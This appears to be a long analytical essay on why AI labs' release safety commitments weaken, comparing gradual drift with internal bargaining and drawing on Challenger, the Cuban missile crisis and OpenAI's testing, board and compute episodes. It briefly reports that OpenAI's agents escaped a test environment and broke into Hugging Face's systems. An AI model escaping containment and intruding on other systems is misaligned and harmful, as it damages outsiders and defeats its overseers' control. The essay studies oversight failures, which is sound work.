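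Vaughan's reply is convincing about the years before the launch, when both engineers and managers accepted the erosion, but less convincing about the final evening. The engineers found no new evidence during the break that made the launch look safer. Only the managers changed their position, while their customer waited on the line. Vaughan did not deny that the schedule mattered, but thought people at NASA had absorbed the pressure so thoroughly that they no longer experienced it as a conflict with safety. Both explanations can be partly right, with drift making the warning hard to prove and pressure helping to settle the matter once the engineers had failed to prove it.

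### Why the steps go in one direction

Small steps often don't cancel out. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). People have some freedom in how they do their work, within three limits: the business fails if costs get too high, staff can't cope if the workload gets too high, and the work becomes unsafe beyond a certain point. Managers push away from the cost limit and staff push away from the workload limit, and both pushes tend to move the work towards the safety limit.

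People feel costs and workload every day, but they may not see the safety limit until they have crossed it. Extra layers of protection can make the limit harder to see. If staff neglect one of a plant's four safeguards, nothing visibly happens, because the other three still hold. Rule-breaking is also an unreliable warning sign because, as Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises Rasmussen's point, people in practice never follow rules to the letter.

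A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced this behaviour. When the simulated organisation was under pressure to perform better, its standard of acceptable performance drifted, and it ended up operating at very high risk. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is internally consistent, but not how common such drift is.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) traces this process over decades. One of its cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 after a screw that controlled the tail failed for lack of grease, killing all 88 people aboard. In the mid-1960s, the greasing interval for this type of aircraft was about 300 flight hours. By 1996, the airline's interval had grown to about 2,550. Each extension was a modest change from the previous interval, and the regulator accepted the schedule. An engineer who proposed going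 from 300 hours to 2,550 in one step would probably have had to defend it at length.

### How eight acceptable steps double the risk

A hypothetical developer can show the arithmetic. It has one release behind it, and it approves a new launch if the measured risk is no more than 10% above that of the launch before. Suppose that every launch uses the full allowance. After $n$ further launches, the risk relative to the original release is

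$$R_n = 1.1^n$$

| Launch after the original | Risk compared with the original | Rise of 10% or less? | Below a fixed ceiling of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.21 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.33 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.46 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 1.61 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 1.77 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 1.95 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 2.14 | Yes | No |

After eight launches, all of which passed review, the risk is 2.14 times the original. A fixed ceiling of 1.5 times the original would have stopped the fifth launch. No reviewer lied, broke a rule or approved a doubling of the risk.

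Measurement error would make this harder to notice. If a test is accurate only to within 15%, a 10% rise may not show up, and reviewers could honestly report no clear change eight times in a row. Using a rival's newest model as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the rival may be doing the same.

The eighth launch in the example may have been the right decision. If the first release was extremely safe, twice its risk may still be very low, and the benefits may have grown faster than the risk. But reviewers can't determine this by comparing the eighth release only with the seventh. OpenAI's comparison of the largest GPT-2 model with the next largest had the same limitation.

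### Four mechanisms in AI laboratories

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues apply these theories to the companies that build frontier models, in what they believe is the first sustained attempt to do so. They compare the companies with NASA before the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its partial meltdown in 1979, and Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these accidents and earlier research.

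| Mechanism | How it works | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and competition make safety work look like friction, until people who urge caution have to prove the danger | Rivalry between a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Each release without a catastrophe lowers the demands on the next, and good benchmark scores count as evidence of safety |
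| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and layers of management keep warnings from the people who could act on them | Safety researchers who left and said that their companies put products first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators grow close to the companies they oversee and rely on them for checks | Developers write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks |

Boeing is the most specific parallel. Its employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was nominally responsible for, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. Frontier developers likewise test their own models against thresholds they wrote. This shows only that drift would be hard to catch, since a company may still check its own work well.

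The other evidence is more ambiguous. People who resign over safety may know well how a company works, but those who think its standards are fine have less reason to speak publicly. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was a serious containment failure, but it would count as normalised deviance only if, as with the O-rings, staff had seen smaller failures before and learned to accept them.

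The choice of cases limits the historical argument. Barkett and colleagues selected the three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happened because they were disasters. The paper has no comparison group of organisations that faced the same conditions and did fine. Deadlines and hierarchy exist in almost every large company, so without that comparison nobody can say how much these mechanisms raise the chance of an accident. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases don't show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in five industries, but researchers who use the concept may well choose settings where it seems to fit.

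They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", since the same departures and rewritten policies could come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at the timing of policy changes, which should follow new safety information if companies are learning and competitive events if standards are drifting.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Press reports about OpenAI's testing are more direct evidence of how practice changed, though they are now old and rely largely on anonymous sources. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to rush GPT-4o's tests so that the model could launch in May. The tests took one week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the week was enough to complete the tests but that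 the timing was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, when they had previously been given several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

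The reports don't describe a series of small steps, though the change looks like drift in that a week of testing would have seemed very short to someone used to six months. The testing period had already fallen to a week by May 2024, and GPT-4's six months may have been unusual. A shorter period can also be as thorough if software does the work that people used to do, though that is less reassuring about dangers that take testers months to discover. GPT-4o's short testing period could just as easily be the result of direct pressure, since its launch date was fixed.

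OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, published days after the second report, made automated tests routine and set no minimum time for testing. This fits the incremental view, in which written procedure is changed to match existing practice. OpenAI would say that it had found a better method, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what the longer tests used to find that the shorter ones miss.

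More recent events point the other way. In 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing test results, whereas in 2024 it had apparently fitted the tests around the release date. Its agreements with four outside firms could also make testing less dependent on a few days before each launch. Still, much of this happened after the Hugging Face break-in, much as NASA redesigned its booster joints after it lost Challenger.

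### What the view predicts

If the incremental view is right, commitments will weaken first in staff's daily decisions, such as how long to run tests, how to interpret a term and which exceptions to allow. The company will change the written commitments later, if at all, to match what it already does. Staff will defend a release by comparing it with the previous one, and most will believe what they say. Investigators won't find a meeting at which someone proposed the whole change.

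The view also predicts that standards will loosen during long stretches without visible harm and tighten after an accident. During those stretches, people would gradually reclassify warning signs as known and tolerable problems, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring erosion. It would count against the view if a developer kept to the same absolute standard through many uneventful releases under commercial pressure, or if someone knowingly weakened a standard a great deal in a single decision.

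### Remedies

Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules would help much on their own, since the people at NASA mostly followed the rules. In a staged release, a developer often moves to the next stage unless someone shows that the current one has failed. Barkett and colleagues would instead require positive evidence of safety before each move. They also propose that the person who can stop the release not report to the managers who want to ship it, and that anyone who raises a safety objection get a written answer.

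They also recommend the "pre-mortem", an exercise in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. This could reveal a long series of small concessions, provided that someone taking part remembers how it began. Outside the company, they want evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access, and a confidential, blame-free system for reporting incidents, like the one American aviation uses.

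Rasmussen's remedy was to make the safety limit visible and let people practise working near it. He expected this to last longer than campaigns for more careful behaviour, which counter the pressures only for a while. A developer could make the limit visible by rerunning the same tests on each new model and comparing the results with a fixed reference as well as with the previous release. The reference can go out of date as tests become too easy and developers learn more about which risks matter. The developer would then have to replace it openly and rescore the old releases on the new scale, because otherwise the replacement would hide the earlier increases.

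All of these remedies take time, and some would stop releases that would have been harmless. An independent power to stop a release would also take the final decision away from the chief executive, who makes it at OpenAI.

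## The bargaining view and how interests settle the terms of release

People inside an AI company disagree about who should be able to stop a release, partly because they want different things from it. Product managers want customers to have the model soon, and safety staff want more time to test it. On the bargaining view, the terms of a release are a settlement between parties like these. What each party gets depends largely on its fallback, meaning what it would get if they failed to agree.

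The bargaining view grew out of research on business firms in the early 1960s. Political scientists then used it to explain government decisions, including some that no participant had wanted at the start.

### The firm as a political coalition

James March, an American organisation theorist, described the executive as a political broker in "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962). Gibbons (2019) recounts in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* that March thought executives can't end conflict in a firm just by paying people and getting them to agree on an overriding goal. March and the economist Richard Cyert developed this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), arguing that individuals have goals but groups don't. They saw a firm as a coalition of the people whose agreement its decisions need, and thought most managers spend more time managing this coalition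 than dealing with the outside world.

Members of a coalition cooperate in return for what Cyert and March called side payments. These can be money, authority, better personal treatment or a say over policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The promise rewards the dean's supporters and also sets the direction of the school. Similarly, an AI company might keep a worried researcher by promising to test its models more thoroughly, and the promise would then become company policy.

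A promise of this kind is fragile because people inside an organisation often can't write an enforceable contract about its future decisions. If the company stops needing the researcher, it loses much of its reason to keep the promise.

A disputed episode from OpenAI's early years shows how this could happen. When the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that was close to building human-level AI. Altman agreed. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei discovered as the deal was closing that it now let Microsoft block any merger, which he thought made the promise nearly meaningless. Altman says he doesn't remember this.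 If Amodei's account is right, Altman made a policy commitment to satisfy one member of the coalition, then conceded most of it to another that was providing the money.

### How a coalition lives with conflict

Cyert and March didn't think coalitions usually settle their disagreements. They used the term "quasi-resolution of conflict" for the ways an organisation keeps working without settling them.

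An organisation with conflicting goals can divide a problem among departments and let each pursue its own goal. It can also look for a decision that everyone can accept, even if nobody thinks it is the best, or attend to its goals in turn. For example, a developer might concentrate on safety for a few months after an accident and on sales in the few months before it seeks new investment. It would never have to decide which matters more, and each department could believe that the company shared its priorities.

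This is easier when a firm has "organisational slack", Cyert and March's term for the resources left over after it has paid its members enough to keep them. Managers can then give several departments what they want. AI developers have little slack in computing power, since training new models, serving customers and safety research all use the same chips. Promising computing power to one team therefore leaves less for the others.

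Conflict also affects the information executives get. Cyert and March expected departments to slant their reports to influence decisions, and expected recipients to allow for this. Safety staff who want more time have a reason to emphasise a worrying test result, and product staff have a reason to call it an artefact of the test. An executive who discounts both may get close to the truth, or may ignore an accurate warning. The rule account depends on evidence reaching the decision-maker largely undistorted.

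### Players and channels

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied a similar idea to governments. He developed it in his 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision*, which he revised with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999. In his governmental politics model, a decision results from bargaining among people who hold different positions, whereas his rational-actor model treats the government as one person.

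A player's job influences what the player sees and wants. Allison used the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". A head of sales and a head of safety could read the same test report and sincerely see different problems in it. Players' power comes from their formal authority, expertise and supporters, from how well they use these advantages, and from how powerful others believe them to be. A player who loses a dispute has less influence in the next one, so players have to choose carefully which disputes to enter.

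Organisations make each type of decision through an established route, which Allison called a circuit in 1968 and an action channel the following year. The channel determines who takes part, when they enter, and who carries out the decision. For example, the American government used its annual budget process to choose which weapons to buy. At OpenAI, the channel for releases runs through the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive. Someone outside this channel may have no opportunity to make their case, however strong it is.

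Deadlines also affect the bargaining. Allison observed that players who hesitate may miss their chance, and that those who admit doubts lose to those who sound certain. Players are therefore under pressure to argue firmly for one side even when the case is nearly balanced. This is a particular problem for safety staff, who may have only suggestive evidence that a model is dangerous when the launch date arrives.

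### How the blockade of Cuba was chosen

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In Allison's account, President John F. Kennedy at first wanted an air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the missiles barely changed the military balance and weren't worth the risk of a nuclear war. The military chiefs wanted to remove Fidel Castro's government. Kennedy's brother Robert had no plan yet, but he feared that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor.

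When McNamara realised that the president was determined to respond strongly, he argued for a naval blockade instead of doing nothing. Robert Kennedy and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen joined him, and the president trusted these three more than he trusted the people who favoured the strike. The Air Force also said it couldn't guarantee that a small strike would succeed, because its planners wrongly assumed that the missiles were mobile. Moving and reassembling them would have taken six days.

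The United States announced a blockade, which none of these men had initially wanted. The rational-actor model would explain it as a sensible middle course between doing nothing and attacking. In Allison's account, though, the choice depended on who allied with whom and on an error that nobody checked. He called his reconstruction tentative, and political scientists have since criticised the theory behind it. But it still gives a reason to check whether a staged release of an AI model is a carefully designed experiment or just the only plan that both the safety and product teams would accept.

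### A bargain over twelve weeks

A simple example shows how a change in fallbacks can change a release date. A developer has finished a model 12 weeks before a rival is due to release a similar one. It can spend each week either testing the model, as the safety staff want, or selling it before the rival arrives, as the product staff want.

If the safety and product staff can't agree, there will be a damaging fight, with resignations and leaked memos, before the chief executive imposes a decision. The safety staff expect the fight to get them the equivalent of 2 weeks of testing, and the product staff expect the equivalent of 6 weeks of early sales. These fallbacks add up to only 8 of the 12 weeks, so the fight would waste 4 weeks that the two sides could share by agreeing.

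The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the agreement in 1950. He started from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. For instance, it shouldn't leave any gains unused, and parties in identical positions should get the same. Nash showed that only one settlement meets all his conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If $d$ is the number of weeks of delay, and $f_s$ and $f_p$ are the fallbacks of the safety and product staff, this means choosing $d$ to maximise

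$$(d - f_s)(12 - d - f_p)$$

With fallbacks of 2 and 6, a delay of 3 weeks gives gains of 1 and 3, whose product is 3. A delay of 5 weeks gives gains of 3 and 1, and again a product of 3. A delay of 4 weeks gives each side a gain of 2 and a product of 4, which is the maximum. In general, the solution is

$$d = f_s + \frac{12 - f_s - f_p}{2}$$

Each side gets its fallback plus half of what the fight would have wasted.

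If another company's model causes a serious incident, journalists and politicians start paying attention to safety staff who complain. A public fight would then hurt the product staff much more than before, so they now have the weaker fallback instead of the safety staff.

| | Safety fallback | Product fallback | Delay | Early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
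| After the incident | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |

The delay doubles, although the developer's own model has the same test results. The measured risk isn't in the formula, so it can affect the outcome only by changing what one side would get without an agreement, for example because a bad test result would bring bad press.

Caring more about safety doesn't get the safety staff a longer delay either. If each week of testing becomes twice as valuable to them, so do every possible deal and their fallback. The product in the formula then doubles for every length of delay, so the best delay is still 4 weeks. The safety staff would need a better fallback to get a longer one.

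The example leaves out that real incidents usually reveal something about the risk, so a longer delay after one could also be a response to evidence. Nash's solution assumes that each side knows the other's fallback and that both will keep the agreement. The second assumption is doubtful inside a company, where one side may be able to reopen the deal a month later. Gibbons raises a similar problem with the Shapley value, another method from game theory for dividing gains.

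### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board turned out to have much less power than its formal authority suggested. The founders had set up OpenAI as a nonprofit with a board obliged to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to the New Yorker investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman on 17 November.

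On the surface, the dispute was about Altman's honesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some board members had seen memos, compiled by Ilya Sutskever and other staff, that accused Altman of deception and manipulation. Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, voted to dismiss Altman and told him of the decision.

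Most of the staff then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. This gave Altman and the staff an excellent fallback, while the board risked being left in charge of a company with hardly any employees. Altman was back within days. Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and he and two other members who had voted for it, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

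In return, the departing members got the investigation they had requested into the allegations against Altman. But the New Yorker reports that the two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, joined after close conversations with Altman.

The episode is evidence that formal authority can fail when the people under it can leave to work elsewhere. It doesn't show that the board lost an argument about safety, because the board wasn't deciding whether to release a particular model. As a result of the episode, several people who might have defended OpenAI's safety commitments lost their board seats, and Sutskever lost his influence while a large commitment depended on him.

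### The pledge of 20% of secured compute

OpenAI had made that commitment on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. The post announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike that aimed to find ways, within four years, to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, where compute means the chips and running time needed to train and run models.

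In May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed the team's budget every quarter, and its leadership routinely refused requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

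OpenAI could deny that this broke the wording of its pledge. It had promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. Proving a breach would require adding up the compute used for all the relevant work, and OpenAI hasn't published those figures.

The timing was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The team's first-year share could therefore be anything from 1% to 20%, so OpenAI could make the promise much weaker without changing its text. The 1–2% that the New Yorker reported would fit the last reading if the team had survived to the fourth year.

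The bargaining view explains the timing of the trouble fairly well. Five of Kahn's sources said that compute became harder to get after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to win its share of compute. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. According to OODA Loop, he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time before he left.

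One source, however, said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. If that's right, losing Sutskever can't explain the whole shortage. The team may never have had enough power to get the compute the company had promised, which would still fit the bargaining view, or the company may have set the figure without working out whether it could spare the chips. These accounts also come from anonymous sources who mostly sympathised with the team, and there is no comparable account from the executives who turned the requests down.

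Fortune (2024) named eight more safety staff who left afterwards, including the cofounder John Schulman, and reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August 2024. Murati, who left that autumn, had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. That role was close to that of a broker as March described it, although she had also helped to decide against the Superalignment team's requests.

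Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. Safety researchers have some power because they can move to a rival, but only while their employer wants to keep them, and once they leave they have no say in its decisions. OpenAI's exit terms reduced this power. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it, and that the company was changing it. Until then, anyone who left and warned the public risked losing a lot of money.

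### The case for bargaining

Bargaining can also improve a decision, although these examples make it look like a way for strong parties to escape their promises. A release affects people in different ways, and there is no agreed method for weighing a security researcher's need for a powerful model against the risk that criminals will misuse it. If each group has a representative who can refuse a bad deal, the settlement will have to account for harms that a single decision-maker might overlook. Lindblom thought government worked in a similar way.

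Bargaining can also make a commitment last longer. A rule that an executive wrote alone may have nobody to defend it once it becomes inconvenient, but safety staff who gave something up to get a rule will notice when the company starts to neglect it. Gibbons takes March's work to imply that organisations with conflicting interests often can't do better than second best, so a messy settlement isn't necessarily a sign of bad management.

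But this argument works only for groups that take part and have some power. Safety staff can speak for the public to some extent, but the company pays them, and they may worry about different risks than the public does. In practice, bargaining over AI releases represents customers and investors much better than it represents people who will never use the model but could suffer from its misuse.

### Can the chief executive simply decide?

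The obvious objection to the bargaining view is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has the last word on a release. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the company, has long argued that Altman shouldn't be trusted, and he repeats this in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*. His worry would make little sense if Altman were only one bargainer among many.

The reply is that executives need other people to carry out their decisions. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, wrote in 1938 that good executives don't issue orders that people can't or won't obey. OpenAI's board issued such an order in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. Even presidents have this problem. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy reportedly ordered the navy to move the blockade closer to the island so that the Soviet leader would have more time to think. Allison calculated from where the navy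 boarded its first ship that the line had probably not moved, though he admitted that this was somewhat speculative.

Giving one person the final say can produce more politics. Gibbons describes a model by the economist Michael Powell in which concentrated control gives everyone else a stronger reason to try to influence whoever has it. If Altman can approve or stop any release, product managers and investors will put their effort into persuading him.

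I think this reply is strongest for major decisions that need many people's cooperation. A chief executive who approves a slightly shorter test or turns down a request for chips may face no resistance. If a defender of the bargaining view took this as proof that the safety staff had a weak fallback, any outcome would fit the theory, since whoever got their way must have had the power. To avoid this, one has to identify the parties and their fallbacks before looking at the result.

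### Where commitments should give way

If the bargaining view is right, a commitment will lose force when the coalition behind it changes, even if the evidence about risk stays the same. The coalition might change because a senior safety researcher leaves, a new investor joins or the board is replaced. Commitments should also become stricter, without any new finding about the model, if a new law or a public scandal gives safety staff a better fallback.

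If the bargaining view is right, the wording should also be vague where the parties disagreed. People who can't agree on a number may agree on a phrase that each can read in their own way, and the argument resumes whenever someone has to apply it. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework could be such a compromise. It could equally reflect uncertainty about how to measure safeguards. Early drafts would help distinguish these explanations, because a compromise would probably have replaced a more precise proposal from one side.

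Finally, if the bargaining view is right, the harm from a settlement should fall on people who had no part in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that Hugging Face presumably had no say in designing. This is weak evidence on its own, since accidents often harm outsiders however a company makes its decisions. Stronger evidence would be a developer repeatedly giving up protections for the public while keeping those that its large customers asked for.

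A precise and expensive commitment would count against the bargaining view if it stayed in force after the people who fought for it had left and nobody who remained had the power to insist on it.

### Giving safety staff a stronger position

A veto over releases would improve the safety staff's position even if they never used it. In the 12-week example, if the product staff couldn't sell anything without the safety staff's consent, the product staff's fallback would drop from 6 weeks to zero. If the safety staff's fallback stayed at 2 weeks, because a long deadlock would hurt them too, the formula would give a delay of 7 weeks instead of 4. Both sides would still have a reason to agree, and the product staff would have more reason to answer safety objections early.

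The veto could also stop useful releases, and its holders might trade it for something else they want, such as a bigger budget. It would have little effect if the chief executive could replace its holders at will. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the leadership for reappointment, so a member might expect to lose the seat for blocking a popular release.

Promises of resources need a different remedy. OpenAI could have stated how many chips the Superalignment team would get each quarter and asked someone outside the research leadership to report whether the team received them. The team could then have pointed to a specific shortfall, and its share would have depended less on Sutskever being there to argue for it.

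Staff also need to be able to leave and speak publicly without losing what they have already earned, since this is often their only fallback. People outside the company could have a role in the release process, though a developer that chooses them itself may pick people who are likely to agree with it.

Formal rights alone may not be enough, since OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. A safety officer's veto would be harder to ignore if a law or a contract with major customers required the officer's signature before release.

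## Where the two views disagree, and how to tell which is right

Giving a safety officer a veto could change the outcome if release terms are set by bargaining. It may do little if the company's standards have drifted, because the officer has probably got used to the looser standards too. The right remedy therefore depends on which view is correct, which is hard to establish because the two overlap.

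### What the views share

Lindblom, best known for defending small steps, also wrote at length about how groups with different interests adapt to each other, which he called "partisan mutual adjustment". Wikisum's *The intelligence of democracy*, a set of anonymous notes on his 1965 book, defines it as coordination among people who have no coordinator, no dominant common purpose, and no rules that fully prescribe how they deal with one another. Pedestrians do this when they step around each other, as do government departments and interest groups, largely by bargaining. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism*, counts partisan mutual adjustment among the five basic assumptions of Lindblom's theory.

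Conflicting interests come up even when one person makes the decision. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an official who has to deal with inflation and cares about full employment, business profits and small savings, among other things. Each of these matters most to a different group, so even a small step helps some groups more than others. The executives Quinn studied also moved in small steps, partly to win support.

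Drift and bargaining can also happen at the same time. Suppose safety and product staff argue before every launch about whether the tests should take 10 days or 12. They are bargaining, but if nobody remembers that the tests once took 40 days, their standard has drifted too.

### Four points of disagreement

The views differ on whether practice loosens before the written commitment does, whether change is gradual, whether the people involved know they are giving something up, and what reverses the change. The contrasts in this table are inferences from the two theories, because no study seems to have tested them against each other on AI releases.

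| Question | What would favour the incremental view | What would favour the bargaining view |
|---|---|---|
| Does practice loosen before the text? | Tests had been getting shorter, or exceptions more common, for several releases before the company edited the document | The company edits the document as part of a deal, and daily practice changes afterwards |
| Is the change gradual? | There are many changes, each small compared with the one before | Nothing changes for a long time, then a lot changes soon after someone gains or loses power |
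| Do people know that they are giving something up? | Messages and minutes from the time treat the change as routine | Messages and minutes from the time record objections and what the objectors got in return |
| What reverses the change? | An accident, a near miss, or a comparison with a much older release | A new law, a scandal or a new ally for the safety staff, even with no new evidence about the risk |

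For example, two hypothetical companies both promise to test every model for 30 days. After six releases, both replace "30 days" in their safety frameworks with "an appropriate period". Their testing records differ, but anyone who reads only the frameworks will see identical edits.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, days of testing | 30 | 27 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
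| Company B, days of testing | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Company A's record looks like drift, since each period is about a tenth shorter than the last. Company B's period dropped between the third and fourth releases, so an investigator would ask what happened in between. If the head of safety left, the drop fits the bargaining view. If the company bought software that did the same tests faster, the shorter period may be a justified revision, and neither view is needed to explain it.

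Tightening that follows a new law, with no new evidence about the risk, helps tell the two views apart because the incremental view gives no particular reason to expect it. Tightening after an accident is less informative, since an accident can shock people into abandoning a standard that had drifted but also gives safety staff a stronger fallback. Unchanged wording doesn't count against the bargaining view, because OpenAI's promise of computing power to the Superalignment team lost most of its force without any edit.

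The pace of change can mislead too. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, show that a decision-maker who follows a very simple rule can behave in complicated ways. In one of their examples, an administrator repeatedly chooses between two options. The administrator becomes more likely to repeat an option that has just worked, and less likely to repeat one that has just failed. If the better option works with probability $p$ and the worse one with probability $q$, the administrator will in the long run choose the better one in this share of decisions:

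$$\frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

Suppose a developer chooses in this way between a strict review, after which 90% of releases go well, and a quick review, after which 80% do. It will keep switching between the two and will use the strict review for only two-thirds of its releases (0.2 divided by 0.3). To outsiders, this could look like a safety camp and a product camp taking turns to win, even if one person with one goal made every decision.

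What people knew at the time is probably the best evidence, since the two views are nearly opposite on this point. It is also the hardest to get, because people interviewed after an accident know how things turned out and may remember having more or fewer doubts than they had.

### What critics found wrong with Allison's method

Much of the bargaining view rests on Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis. Political scientists have found several faults in that account, and someone explaining an AI release could easily repeat them.

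Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that Allison made the president look too weak. A president chooses most of the other players, sets the rules, and decides whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy's job did not entitle him to a part in the Cuban missile crisis, but he was one of the most important people in the room because his brother wanted him there. When the president's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site that had shot down an American plane, the president overruled them. Similarly, if a chief executive appoints a safety committee and can replace its members, the committee's agreement with the chief executive is weak evidence that they compromised.

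Krasner also doubted that people's jobs determine what they want. In 1962, the defense secretary was among those who most wanted to avoid force. Later, during the Vietnam War, the defense secretary argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military. So an analyst can't assume that a head of safety opposed a release, or that a head of product supported it, without a record of what they said.

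Krasner also objects that Allison overstates how much politics explains. Ten days passed between the decision to fly over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Allison blamed a struggle between the CIA and the Air Force over who would control the flights. But a plane had set out after five days and turned back with engine trouble, and bad weather then caused more delay, so the struggle could account for at most half of the ten days. Similarly, if an AI model launches two weeks late and two teams were arguing at the time, an analyst still has to check whether the argument caused the delay.

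The incremental view has a problem of its own. Krasner pointed out that if organisations mostly follow routines, what they do today should differ only slightly from what they did yesterday. That can't explain events such as President Nixon's visit to China. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model with a planned release, is also hard to describe as a small adjustment.

Krasner's main worry was that theories like Allison's excuse leaders. If a bureaucratic machine led the United States into Vietnam, voters had nobody to blame. Krasner thought the beliefs of Presidents Kennedy and Johnson explained the war. Both views of AI releases could excuse leaders in the same way. A chief executive could say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody decided to shorten the safety tests. But someone chose the launch dates and the number of testers, and could have foreseen the effect on the tests.

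Krasner did find Allison more convincing on how decisions are carried out. During the crisis, the American navy was forcing Soviet submarines to surface while the president didn't know it had made contact with them. This suggests also looking at how AI companies carry out a release after approving it. A chief executive may decide to give a model only to trusted customers, but sales and support staff then decide, application by application, who counts as trusted.

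### Disagreeing about goals or about facts

Bendor and Hammond pointed out that people who want the same thing can still argue fiercely about how to get it, which matters especially in disputes over safety. They cite earlier work suggesting that people with different goals will bargain, whereas people who share a goal but hold different beliefs will try to persuade each other. Kennedy's advisers may mostly have been trying to persuade each other. Bendor and Hammond found few signs of coalitions, traded favours or leaks in the group's deliberations, and no evidence that the president had wanted something other than the blockade he chose.

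At an AI company, a product manager and a safety researcher might both want to avoid helping criminals and disagree only about whether a filter works. A good test of the filter could then settle the argument. If they are instead bargaining, the test will settle little, because the side it contradicts will look for another reason to hold its position. An investigator could therefore check whether people changed their minds when a new result came in. If they did, the bargaining view doesn't fit the case well.

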